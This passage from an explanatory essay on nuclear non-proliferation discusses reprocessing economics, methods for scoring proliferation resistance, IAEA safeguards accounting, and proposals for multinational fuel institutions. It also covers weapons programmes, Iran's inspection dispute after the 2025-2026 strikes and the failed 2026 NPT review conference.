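Van Doren argued that countries did not need to separate plutonium yet, even if they might need it later. Ordinary reactors could run for their whole expected lives without recycling, and stored spent fuel would remain available if uranium became scarce. Supporters of reprocessing called the once-through cycle the "throw-away" option, and he suggested "stow-away" as a more accurate name. Countries that separated plutonium before a particular breeder needed it would pay heavily now for a possible benefit later, and would have to guard a stockpile in the meantime.

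He made a similar argument about waste. Reprocessing reduces the volume of the most radioactive waste, but it produces other waste and leaves contaminated buildings that someone eventually has to take down. Van Doren said the United States faced waste and clean-up costs for one reprocessing plant that would greatly exceed the cost of the plant itself. He allowed one partial exception, the fuel from Britain's older Magnox reactors, which corrodes quickly in water, but Britain had just completed a large dry store that would make reprocessing this fuel less urgent.

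He argued for waiting partly because reprocessing would be easier after some of the radioactivity had decayed. The same decay would also make reprocessing easier for a government that wanted the plutonium for weapons. Storage keeps the energy option open, but it leaves future governments with plutonium that is less and less protected by radiation.

This matters much less over the 20 years Van Doren was discussing than over the century or more that spent fuel might wait for disposal. His argument was stronger for the decision governments faced in 1980, because they could postpone reprocessing and change their minds later, but could not take back the experience or plutonium a reprocessing industry had already produced.

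The American government kept to this position after the evaluation ended. Hanrahan quotes Gerard Smith as saying in Vienna that the United States could "prudently defer" moves towards a plutonium economy. Hanrahan's office told the regulators that the evaluation's conclusions on reprocessing did not conflict with NASAP's. The evaluation's conclusions support the American policy, but they concern cost and waste more than weapons. On weapons, American officials thought the evaluation had played down the danger of plutonium.

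Other American critics thought their government had not gone nearly far enough. In *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (Foreign Affairs, 1980), Amory Lovins, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross argued that every fission technology unavoidably carries the potential for weapons, because it uses or produces material that can be concentrated into an explosive and brings with it much of the necessary knowledge and equipment. They concluded that an effective non-proliferation policy was impossible as long as countries remained committed to nuclear power, but might become possible if those countries gave it up.

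They started from much the same premise as the European Commission, that no fuel cycle is free of risk, but reached the opposite conclusion. The objection that a government can build weapons without a power industry applies fully to them. But the industry might still matter, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, because much of the early work for a weapons programme looks the same as civilian work. A government can therefore defend each step as peaceful and run less political risk. A government without nuclear power would find a large purchase of nuclear equipment much harder to explain.

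Later events supported Van Doren's view of the economics, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* attributes the end of commercial reprocessing there to rising costs as well as worries about plutonium stockpiles. It also notes that some American policymakers have become interested in reprocessing again, mainly because it might reduce the volume and toxicity of nuclear waste, one of the benefits Van Doren had disputed.

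### Acton's objection

By the 2000s, governments were again funding fuel cycles that they described as proliferation resistant. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2009) that many of these systems would be resistant only if their owners chose to use them as the designers intended. He had no objection to making diversion more difficult or easier to detect, but he thought that ignoring the politics could make the technology irrelevant or even harmful.

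One of his examples was DUPIC, a fuel cycle that interested South Korea and Canada. It would turn spent fuel from light-water reactors into fuel for Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors, without separating the plutonium. The heavy-water reactors would discharge plutonium less attractive for weapons than what they usually produce. But Canada also hoped that DUPIC would help it sell more of these reactors. A country that bought one could legally run it on natural uranium instead, and doing so would seem quite normal. More countries might then have a better source of weapons material than they would have had without DUPIC.

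Breeder reactors have a similar problem. The uranium blanket around a breeder's core produces plutonium that is very good for weapons. Some designers proposed reprocessing the blanket together with the core to mix this plutonium with poorer material. Acton pointed out that nothing technical, legal or political would prevent the owner from reprocessing the two separately.

Acton's examples go a step beyond the evaluation's argument. In 1980, people mostly imagined a government breaking its promises by modifying a plant or seizing material. In his examples, the government removes the protection without breaking any rule, so inspectors have no violation to report. The barrier may not even buy time, because other governments have no clear reason to respond.

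He also doubted that other countries would copy improved reprocessing methods. France and the United States were developing methods that leave plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements, but other countries could still choose the ordinary method, which is simpler, well documented and legal. Japan had recently spent about $20 billion on a plant that used a slightly modified version of the ordinary method, and was unlikely to replace the plant. An American decision to reprocess might therefore encourage others to do so without persuading them to use the American technology.

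Acton's argument works best against measures that an owner can easily undo. Converting a research reactor and leaving plutonium in spent fuel are also technical measures, but a country without sensitive plants would find them much harder to reverse. His examples show that designers should ask how easily the owner could use a system differently and whether any agreement forbids it.

This is why he wanted political scientists to help assess new fuel cycles. The IAEA's definition of proliferation resistance, as quoted by the National Academies, already allowed for some of this because it covers institutional arrangements and safeguards as well as technical design. The same equipment can therefore be more resistant in one country than in another, and can become less resistant when an agreement ends.

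## Attempts since 1980 to measure proliferation resistance

The evaluation's participants declined to rank the fuel cycles, but governments paying for new reactors still wanted to know which designs would be hardest to misuse. Some analysts were already trying to measure this while the evaluation was under way. In 1978, Papazoglou and colleagues used multi-attribute utility analysis, in which the analyst scores a system on several characteristics, weights each score by importance, and adds up the results. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) lists three more such studies by 1982.

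The problem with combining scores is that the ranking can change with the weights. Suppose one design scores 8 out of 10 for technical difficulty and 3 for the chance of detection, while another scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, both total 5.5. If difficulty counts for 60 percent, the first design ranks first, by 6.0 to 5.2. If detection counts for 60 percent, the second does, by 5.8 to 5.0. Engineering analysis cannot determine the right weights, because they depend on what a particular government fears and how much of a hurry it is in.

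### Intrinsic and extrinsic barriers

Interest revived in the 1990s, when the United States had to decide what to do with surplus military plutonium. In 1999, the U.S. Department of Energy set up a task force, known as TOPS, under its Nuclear Energy Research Advisory Committee (NERAC). Its report, *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001), divided the obstacles to misuse into intrinsic and extrinsic barriers. Intrinsic barriers are part of the material or the plant, such as the radioactivity of spent fuel or a layout that makes equipment hard to reach. Extrinsic barriers are outside measures, such as inspections, guards, treaties and export controls.

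The task force then rated how much each intrinsic barrier matters against four adversaries. It rated the importance of radiation as "very low" against a technically advanced government acting openly and "high" against a group with no state behind it. It rated the importance of making a facility unattractive to someone seeking weapons material as "moderate" against the same government and "very low" against the group. A designer with money for only one improvement would therefore choose differently depending on the adversary. The ratings largely agree with the 1980 verdict, although they were the task force's judgements, not measurements.

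NERAC thought the two kinds of barrier could partly substitute for each other, so a system with better intrinsic barriers would need less intensive and less costly inspection. It also saw a risk in relying on institutions alone, because a government can leave a treaty, expel inspectors or stop paying the guards. Intrinsic barriers depend less on continued cooperation, though the owner may be able to remove them and radiation fades over time.

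The task force wanted numerical measures but settled for descriptions because, according to a Department of Energy annex on the method, it was short of time and good measures were hard to devise. For a trial in Chicago in June 2000, reactor developers volunteered to assess particular systems at short notice, but their papers differed so much in completeness that nobody could use them to compare the systems. NERAC conceded that the method's value was "not clearly demonstrated" and that most of the findings were not new.

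It still asked for at least $25 million in additional research money for 2002. Of this, $15 million to $18 million would go to intrinsic barriers, $5 million to $8 million to safeguards and material protection, and perhaps $2 million to better assessment methods. That division is odd for a group that called institutional measures essential, if not dominant, though its job was to find technical opportunities and governments were already paying for safeguards research elsewhere.

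### The Generation IV method

The most developed method came from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on six advanced reactor designs. The forum's 2002 research roadmap judged all six to be proliferation resistant, according to Duggan's summary, but the forum later acknowledged that a lack of accepted measures had limited that assessment. In December 2002, the month the roadmap came out, it formed a working group to develop a better method. The group published the full method in 2006 and revised it in 2011 after trying it on a hypothetical sodium-cooled fast reactor with its own fuel plant.

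An assessment has four main steps:

1. **Define the adversary and its aim.** The analysts state what the government can already do, what kind of arsenal it wants, and whether it will act secretly or openly.
2. **List the pathways.** They divide the system into parts, find the material or equipment that someone could misuse in each, and trace the possible sequences of actions from there to a weapon.
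3. **Score each pathway.** They use the six measures below.
4. **Compare the pathways.** They look for the ones that offer the least resistance.

For each measure, the working group suggests a scale with five levels, from "very low" to "very high" resistance.

| Measure | Suggested scale | Very low resistance | Very high resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the attempt fails for technical reasons | Up to 5% | Above 95% |
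| Cost | Yearly cost as a share of the military budget | Up to 5% | Above 100% |
| Time | Time from the first action | Under 3 months | Over 30 years |
| Material type | How much a weapons programme would want the material | Highly enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards detect the attempt | Up to 5% | Above 95% |
| Detection efficiency | Electricity generated per inspector-day | Under 0.01 gigawatt-years | Over 0.3 gigawatt-years |

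The first four measures depend mainly on intrinsic features. The two detection measures depend on both the design and the inspection arrangements, so the method assesses a reactor together with its safeguards.

Analysts combine the steps of a pathway differently for each measure. They add up costs, and add up times unless the adversary can do two things at once. For detection, they multiply the chances of being missed at every step and subtract the result from one:

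P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a pathway has three steps and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing each, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. This assumes the chances are independent. If one false document or one missing camera would hide all three steps, the figure could be close to 50 percent.

The working group itself points out a flaw in the last measure, detection efficiency. The fuel in a pebble-bed reactor consists of a very large number of small balls. Having so many separate items can help make the reactor resistant to proliferation, but it also gives inspectors more to count. The reactor can therefore score badly on it because of a feature that protects it.

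### One design and two governments

An example shows why the first step matters so much. Two imaginary countries, A and B, each run an ordinary light-water reactor on a once-through cycle, under inspection. A has a centrifuge plant but cannot reprocess, and B has a reprocessing plant but cannot enrich. Each could start from the reactor's fresh fuel, which would need further enrichment, or from its spent fuel, which would need reprocessing.

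The scores below are illustrative, and a low score means little resistance. The times and costs are based on NASAP's 1980 estimates, and the other scores are assumptions. Detection efficiency is left out because the reactor and its inspectors are the same throughout.

| Measure | A, fresh fuel | A, spent fuel | B, fresh fuel | B, spent fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Very low | Medium | High | Very low |
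| Cost | Very low | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Time | Very low | Medium | Medium | Very low |
| Material type | Very low | Medium | Very low | Medium |
| Detection probability | High | High | High | High |

The cost score also depends on the country. NASAP's $100 million for a first enrichment plant is about $400 million in today's money. Spread over three years, that is roughly 7 percent of a $2 billion annual military budget, which counts as "low", but less than 1 percent of a $20 billion one, which counts as "very low".

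For Government A, the fresh fuel is the weak point, because it offers less resistance than the spent fuel on three measures and no more on the other two. For Government B, the spent fuel is easier, cheaper and quicker to use, but yields material less desirable for a weapons programme. The Generation IV International Forum's method does not weight the measures, so both pathways stay on the list of those that deserve attention, and the choice between them is left to people who know more about the government. If Government B is in a hurry, the spent fuel is very probably the weak point.

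The same reactor therefore needs different protection in the two countries. Inspectors should worry most about fresh fuel and the centrifuge plant in the first country, and about spent fuel and the reprocessing plant in the second.

The working group assesses theft separately, by the probability that the attempt succeeds, the consequences if it does, and the resources needed for protection. Covering thieves would therefore take more than extra columns. The group also warns analysts not to combine results for different threats into one total. A single score for proliferation resistance would hide the difference between thieves and governments, which the 1980 verdict depended on.

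### What the method leaves out

The Generation IV method assesses what would happen if a government tried to acquire nuclear weapons, without estimating how likely it is to try. Engineers therefore don't have to guess at foreign leaders' intentions, but the method, like NASAP's comparison, cannot be used to estimate how much a new reactor would change the number of countries with nuclear weapons. NERAC expected any particular civilian technology to have a modest effect on that number.

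The labels are also easy to misread. A pathway that scores "very high" is more resistant than competing pathways on that measure, and the working group warns against treating the label as a judgment of the reactor. The scale for materials is coarse. Its low-enriched category is nominally 5 percent uranium-235 and its highly enriched category 95 percent, so analysts have to interpolate for the 19.75 percent fuel that many new reactors would use. Physicists were disputing that fuel's proliferation resistance in 2024.

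The IAEA's International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO) sets basic principles, derives requirements from them, and gives each requirement indicators with acceptable limits. An assessor then checks whether a system meets those limits. This suits a country deciding whether a planned system is good enough, while the Generation IV method is better for helping a designer find where a system is weakest. The two groups have worked to make their methods compatible, and INPRO has added a study of how a government might acquire or divert material.

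The IAEA reported that 34 countries and the European Commission had joined INPRO by November 2011. INPRO's weakness is that each member country carries out its own assessment, and a government that has already decided to build a system has an obvious reason to find that it passes.

### When two methods disagreed

Most of the ready-made methods in use by 2013 were responses to TOPS, according to the National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013). Its list includes SAPRA, the Simplified Approach for Proliferation Resistance Assessment, which relied on scores from a panel of experts. SAPRA was developed by Areva, a French company that sold reprocessing to electricity companies, and it rated fuel cycles with and without reprocessing as comparable. Acton pointed out that the Generation IV method had reached the opposite conclusion.

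SAPRA's result was convenient for Areva, but that does not prove anyone cheated. Engineers who have spent their careers in well-guarded reprocessing plants may sincerely think such plants are hard to misuse. NASAP's ranking suited its sponsor too. The Department of Energy was also paying for research on a newer reprocessing method called UREX, and a committee reviewing that research for the department saw "potential for a major nonproliferation advance". Knowing who paid for an assessment is a reason to check it, but does not show which side is right.

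Outsiders can check an assessment much more easily when the experts show their reasoning. If the experts publish only an index, an outsider cannot tell whether two fuel cycles scored the same because they are equally hard to misuse, or because strong scores at several stages made up for one very weak stage. The Generation IV method is clearly better than SAPRA on this point, because it requires analysts to keep the measures separate and record their assumptions, which lets a critic find the judgement that decided the result.

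But its scores also rely heavily on expert judgement, especially early in a design, and its working group included people from reactor developers and national nuclear laboratories. The group recommends outside review but lets the sponsor decide whether to have one. A mixed panel does not guarantee a clear answer either. The TOPS task force included both an employee of COGEMA, the French reprocessing company later part of Areva, and Thomas Cochran, the environmentalist from NASAP's review panel. They agreed on what research to fund, but the task force did not rank the fuel cycles.

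### Recent assessments

Since 2021, the Generation IV working group has been updating its 2011 papers on the six designs, along with a paper on issues the designs share. The papers mainly describe for designers which features help or hinder protection and what needs more work, without identifying a best design.

A National Academies study of advanced reactors and their fuel cycles, published in November 2022, was more direct. It concluded that cycles that separate weapons-usable material carry greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than a once-through cycle in which the spent fuel is buried. It recommended that the United States keep using the once-through cycle for the foreseeable future while continuing research on the alternatives. This is close to NASAP's conclusion 42 years earlier, despite the work on new reprocessing methods in between.

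American policy has since moved the other way. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to recommend a national policy on spent fuel and to evaluate reprocessing and recycling. He also told it to stop diluting and burying most surplus military plutonium and to offer the material to industry as fuel for advanced reactors. The order contained no new evidence that recycling had become harder to misuse.

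None of the official assessments described here claims that a design removes the need for safeguards. NERAC wrote that no reactor or fuel cycle is "foolproof", and that every nuclear power programme would have to remain under institutional controls. The Generation IV method assumes that the government it is testing has accepted international inspection, so even an excellent score would not justify ending inspections.

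Some new reactor designs will need more inspection work. In a light-water reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers. In most molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in a hot, intensely radioactive liquid that circulates through the plant, so there are no assemblies to count. Inspectors would have to measure the material instead, and they would face the same accounting problems as at a reprocessing plant.

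## Safeguards and institutional measures: what was proposed and what happened

The evaluation put institutions and inspection ahead of technical measures, although most of the institutions were only proposals in 1980. Inspection has since become much more capable, but governments built very few of the proposed institutions.

### How inspectors look for missing material

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, IAEA inspectors check the government's accounts by working out a balance:

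missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, separates 8,000 from spent fuel, ships 7,900 and has 560 at the end. The balance is 40 kilograms short, or five significant quantities. But a 1 percent error in measuring the separated plutonium would be 80 kilograms, so a shortfall of 40 could easily occur even if nobody had taken anything.

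A government could take more than 80 kilograms without much risk of detection. If 80 kilograms is the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the error, inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm can raise an alarm only when the measured shortfall reaches about 130 kilograms. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss only if the government took about 260 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

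Closing the accounts every month helps. About 670 kilograms pass through in a month, and the same calculation gives about 22 kilograms, still nearly three significant quantities. Some errors also repeat. A scale that reads slightly low in January will probably do so again in February, so a government that took a little every month could accumulate a lot.

Real plants have had differences of this size with no sign of theft. In 2003, Japan disclosed that the accounts at its Tokai plant were 206 kilograms short after 25 years, about 3 percent of the plutonium involved. It later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, mainly by recalculating how much had been in the spent fuel and how much had left with the waste. At Britain's THORP plant, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed cell for months, until the operator found the leak in 2005 while following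 up a discrepancy in its accounts.

The U.S. Department of Energy said that accounting alone was not adequate for large reprocessing plants, so the IAEA would have to rely more on containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, closed vessels and seals that show tampering, which limit how material can leave. Surveillance means cameras and radiation detectors that monitor those exits. This equipment helps inspectors interpret a shortfall in the plutonium accounts, although it doesn't measure how much is missing. If the seals are intact and the detectors recorded nothing radioactive leaving, a 40-kilogram shortfall is probably a measurement error.

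The IAEA thought this combination had good prospects once engineers had developed the equipment. The department was more cautious: it expected the measures to be expensive and to intrude on a plant's operation enough for governments to notice, and it thought their effectiveness would remain uncertain until someone tried them on a large scale.

### International plutonium storage

The institutional proposals were meant to prevent any single government from controlling plutonium or the plants that separate it. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman 2004), a reprint of a 1981 essay, described this as control over misuse, whereas safeguards offer only detection.

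The IAEA's founding statute already allowed for a plutonium store. Under the proposal, a country that reprocessed fuel would keep the plutonium its reactors needed soon and deposit the rest under international control. It would get plutonium back by showing a peaceful use for it. The U.S. Department of Energy wanted rules on where the stores could be, how secure they had to be, and when and in what form plutonium could leave them.

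If the plutonium were stored in the depositor's own country, the government could still seize it, but it would have to break an agreement openly, and everyone would know at once.

An IAEA expert group worked on international plutonium storage from 1978 to 1982 but could not agree on how much plutonium counted as surplus or how far the agency could question a request to withdraw it. Countries with large plutonium programmes wanted release to be nearly automatic, which would have left the agency little control over withdrawals. The Commission of the European Communities supported the idea in principle, but only if the system did not discriminate or hinder the legitimate activities of Europe's nuclear industry.

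In 1997, nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Japan, agreed to a much weaker arrangement, a set of voluntary guidelines for managing civilian plutonium. Each country keeps its own plutonium but is expected to publish its stocks every year and consider the balance between supply and demand when planning to reprocess. China's last published figure was for the end of 2016.

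Publication did not stop stocks from growing. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, or more than 17,000 significant quantities, largely for breeder reactors it never built. In January 2025 the government decided to put it into a stable form for eventual burial. An international store would have been useful, although Britain already had nuclear weapons and was never one of the countries the proposal's supporters worried about.

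### Multinational plants

If several governments own a plant together, none of them can easily turn it to military use without the others noticing. The U.S. Department of Energy thought shared ownership would also make it politically harder for the host country to expel inspectors. A few large plants could replace many small national ones. But the evaluation's participants had warned that multinational plants could spread sensitive technology, and the department made the same point.

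Western Europe had already tried three versions:

- **Eurochemic** was a reprocessing plant in Belgium that 13 countries owned. It operated from 1966 to 1974, and training engineers from its member countries was one of its purposes.
- **Urenco** is a centrifuge enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s. The three partners shared the technology.
- **Eurodif** was an enrichment company whose plant was in France. Its foreign shareholders were entitled to enriched uranium, but France kept the most sensitive technology to itself.

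According to Scheinman, the founders' motives were mainly commercial and technical, and no venture required its members to give up similar work at home. He thought joint ownership would achieve little by itself, because each partner in a reprocessing plant could take away its share of the plutonium. Any useful agreement would also have to cover what the plant produced.

The warning about technology had already come true. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan at the end of 1975, almost two years before the evaluation began. Shared ownership was not clearly to blame, since a careless subcontractor could have leaked a national plant's designs too. But Urenco's experience did not support the hope that multinational ownership would contain the technology.

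Eurodif protected its technology better, but its arrangement with Iran failed. Iran bought an indirect share under the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its enrichment contract, later asked for its uranium, and never received any. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

No multinational reprocessing plant has operated since Eurochemic closed. The outcome was closer to the department's less ambitious alternative, in which a few national plants served foreign customers. France and Britain reprocessed fuel for Japan, Germany and others for commercial reasons. This probably kept some customers from building large plants of their own, but it also left them owning tonnes of separated plutonium.

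Governments and officials have since revived the idea of multinational control. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in 2003 that only plants under multinational control should enrich or reprocess. Russia opened an enrichment centre at Angarsk to foreign shareholders in 2007, without giving them access to the technology. In spring 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium but disagreed about whether any of the enrichment could take place in Iran.

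### Spent fuel and assured supply

International spent fuel management was meant to remove one reason for reprocessing. A country with nowhere to put its spent fuel could send it to a shared store, where the plutonium would stay unseparated and outside that country's control. Another IAEA expert group studied this idea until 1982, but its work did not lead to an international store.

The main difficulty was finding a country to host foreign spent fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy urged the United States to carry out its offer to store it, but Congress never provided for a programme as large as Carter had proposed. In 2016 an official inquiry in South Australia recommended building an international store there to earn revenue, but a citizens' jury rejected the plan. The closest existing arrangement is for a supplier to take back its own fuel, as Russia agreed in 2005 to do for Iran's Bushehr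 power plant.

Other proposals dealt with the fear that suppliers would cut off a country's fuel for political reasons. The department doubted that buyers would trust any single guarantee, so it suggested three layers: stronger agreements between individual countries, shared stockpiles and cross-guarantees among suppliers, and an international fuel bank to cover interruptions unrelated to the buyer's conduct on non-proliferation.

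In 1980 the IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to negotiate the principles. Buyers wanted suppliers to promise not to change the terms of a contract after signing it. They still resented a 1978 United States law that had changed the terms for many of the country's customers. Suppliers wanted to remain free to respond if a buyer's behaviour changed. The committee gave up in 1987, and a United Nations conference on nuclear cooperation failed the same year over similar disagreements.

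The fuel bank took much longer, but it is the one proposal that governments carried out roughly as described. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for it in 2006, with money from Warren Buffett, and governments contributed about twice as much. The IAEA opened the building in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received the first uranium in October 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the first core of one large reactor.

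A country can buy from the fuel bank only if its own supply has stopped for reasons other than an ordinary commercial dispute and the IAEA has no outstanding concerns about its safeguards. These conditions are sensible, but they make the bank useful mainly to countries that other governments already trust, so it could not have reassured Iran. No country needed the bank in its first five years.

The talks of the 1980s failed partly because the expected uranium shortage never came. Governments had feared scarcity and the spread of breeder reactors, but countries cancelled reactors and uranium became cheap, so few had an urgent reason to accept foreign control in exchange for secure fuel. Scheinman gave another explanation before the talks ended, which was that institutions can reinforce a consensus but not replace one. The Commission of the European Communities also thought it an illusion to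 expect easy agreement.

Governments therefore barely tried the measures that the evaluation had ranked first, so the record cannot show whether the ranking was right. They relied instead on inspection, export controls and pressure on particular countries. The guidelines that the exporters' group in London published in 1978 only recommended multinational involvement in sensitive plants, but the main suppliers largely stopped selling such plants. Khan's network later bought components from private companies, which showed the limits of an agreement among governments.

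### Where four weapons programmes got their material

Four countries with weapons programmes provide a test of the evaluation's view that a determined government would find a way around technical barriers.

| Country | Main source of material | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Centrifuges at Kahuta | Nothing, because Pakistan never joined the treaty or put the plant under safeguards |
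| Iraq | Secret enrichment plants, mainly using electromagnets | Declared sites only |
| North Korea | Plutonium from a reactor at Yongbyon, later also centrifuges | The reactor, from 1992 to 2002, but not the centrifuges |
| Iran | Centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow | Both plants, after outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009 |

Pakistan first sought weapons material through the civilian fuel cycle. France had agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant under safeguards but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Bhutto had reportedly counted on the plant, but Pakistan was already building centrifuges by then, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Export restraint probably denied Pakistan a second source of material but did not stop the programme.

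Iraq was the worst failure of inspection, because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and appeared to be complying. Inspectors regularly visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, while scientists in other buildings on the site worked on enrichment. The IAEA could ask to inspect undeclared places but had never used this power to look for a secret plant. It learned the size of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

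North Korea is a better case for inspection. Inspectors found a mismatch in its plutonium accounts early, in 1992, and they were right. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected hidden waste, and North Korea refused. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The U.S. Department of Energy had written in 1980 that countries were unlikely to agree in advance on automatic sanctions, but that everyone had to see that a breach would have wide-ranging consequences. North Korea faced sanctions and was offered deals, but neither stopped it.

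None of these governments got its bomb material by secretly removing plutonium from a commercial power programme, the danger that many of the technical measures addressed. North Korea came closest, with a small reactor that it described as a power plant.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that a government's declarations could be accurate and still leave out a weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement to let inspectors check whether its declarations are complete.

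The country has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and research that does not use any nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes as little as two hours' when they are already on a site. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the dust. Enrichment plants leave microscopic particles that are hard to clean up completely, and in 2003 samples taken this way revealed highly enriched uranium at Natanz that Iran had not declared.

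The IAEA also replaced the 180-day rule for reporting new plants. Since the early 1990s it has asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran announced in 2007 that it would no longer follow the new rule.

More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 without ever ratifying it. The protocol does not let inspectors search anywhere at will, and they still need some idea of where to look. For secret plants, that information has often come from foreign intelligence agencies.

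### Iran since June 2025

By 2025, Iran's most worrying material came from plants that inspectors knew about and visited. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above what its power reactor needed, and reporting the amounts. Scheinman had warned in 2004 about countries that would build up such capabilities openly and legally while staying in the treaty. Inspectors can precisely measure a declared stockpile as it grows, but that growth involves no diversion for them to detect.

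The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, over older questions about undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

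Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA last put Iran's near-weapons-grade stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. This fits the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from the stock if it chose to. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

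Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on the day the strikes began. In its November 2026 report, the agency acknowledged that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. If Iran had declared the plant earlier, as the changed rule required, inspectors would have had time to see it.

The dispute became harder to settle after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. In June Grossi still sounded confident about inspections, and Bloomberg's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026) quoted him as saying, "This is going to happen". By November inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged.

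Iran argues that it cannot discuss the monitoring of sites that the American president is threatening to bomb. It also worries that information given to inspectors could leak, and it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspections would have to wait until the IAEA condemned the attacks. He denied that Iran was hiding anything.

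The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the November board meeting that nothing technical prevented a visit. As Murphy reported, they warned that the agency had been without "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and records that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. Once it breaks, they have to find and measure the material again, and if some is missing, they may be unable to tell whether it is under rubble or in a secret plant.

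Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, but so is the agency's concern, because a government that wanted to hide uranium would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out. Outsiders now know less about Iran's most dangerous material than they did before the strikes.

### The 2026 treaty conference

The same dispute helped prevent agreement at the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally held every five years. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks, but on 22 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected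 that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

This was the third such failure in a row, after those in 2015 and 2022. Viet called it "disastrous for this regime", though the Arms Control Association also reported that countries expressed general support for the treaty throughout. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) pointed out that a single regional issue had caused the deadlock each time, and argued that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

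The failure did not change any country's legal obligations. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and inspections do not depend on a conference document. The failure could still do harm over time, because further inspections are voluntary and countries that doubt the treaty's fairness have less reason to accept them.

### Did the institutions keep the number of nuclear states low?

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do, and only two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, built their first nuclear explosive after the evaluation ended. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

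On one reading, the treaty and its inspectors deserve much of the credit. A government is more likely to forgo nuclear weapons if it can check that its neighbours are doing the same. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and later joined the treaty. Inspection also makes a declared plant a risky place to start a weapons programme, which may be why governments built secret plants. Building a secret plant is slower and more expensive than using an existing civilian one.

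The other reading is that most countries held back for different reasons. Many of the treaty's members never wanted a bomb, so their restraint is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Several of the members most able to build one, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had American protection. The United States made South Korea cancel its planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s. Taiwan closed its weapons programme in 1988 after an informant told the Americans about it, and inspectors played little part. In Argentina and Brazil, elected civilian governments had replaced military ones before the inspections began.

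Alliances cannot explain every case either. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, had the industry to build nuclear weapons, and seriously considered it. Both gave up the idea after the treaty became available, though cost and domestic opposition mattered too.

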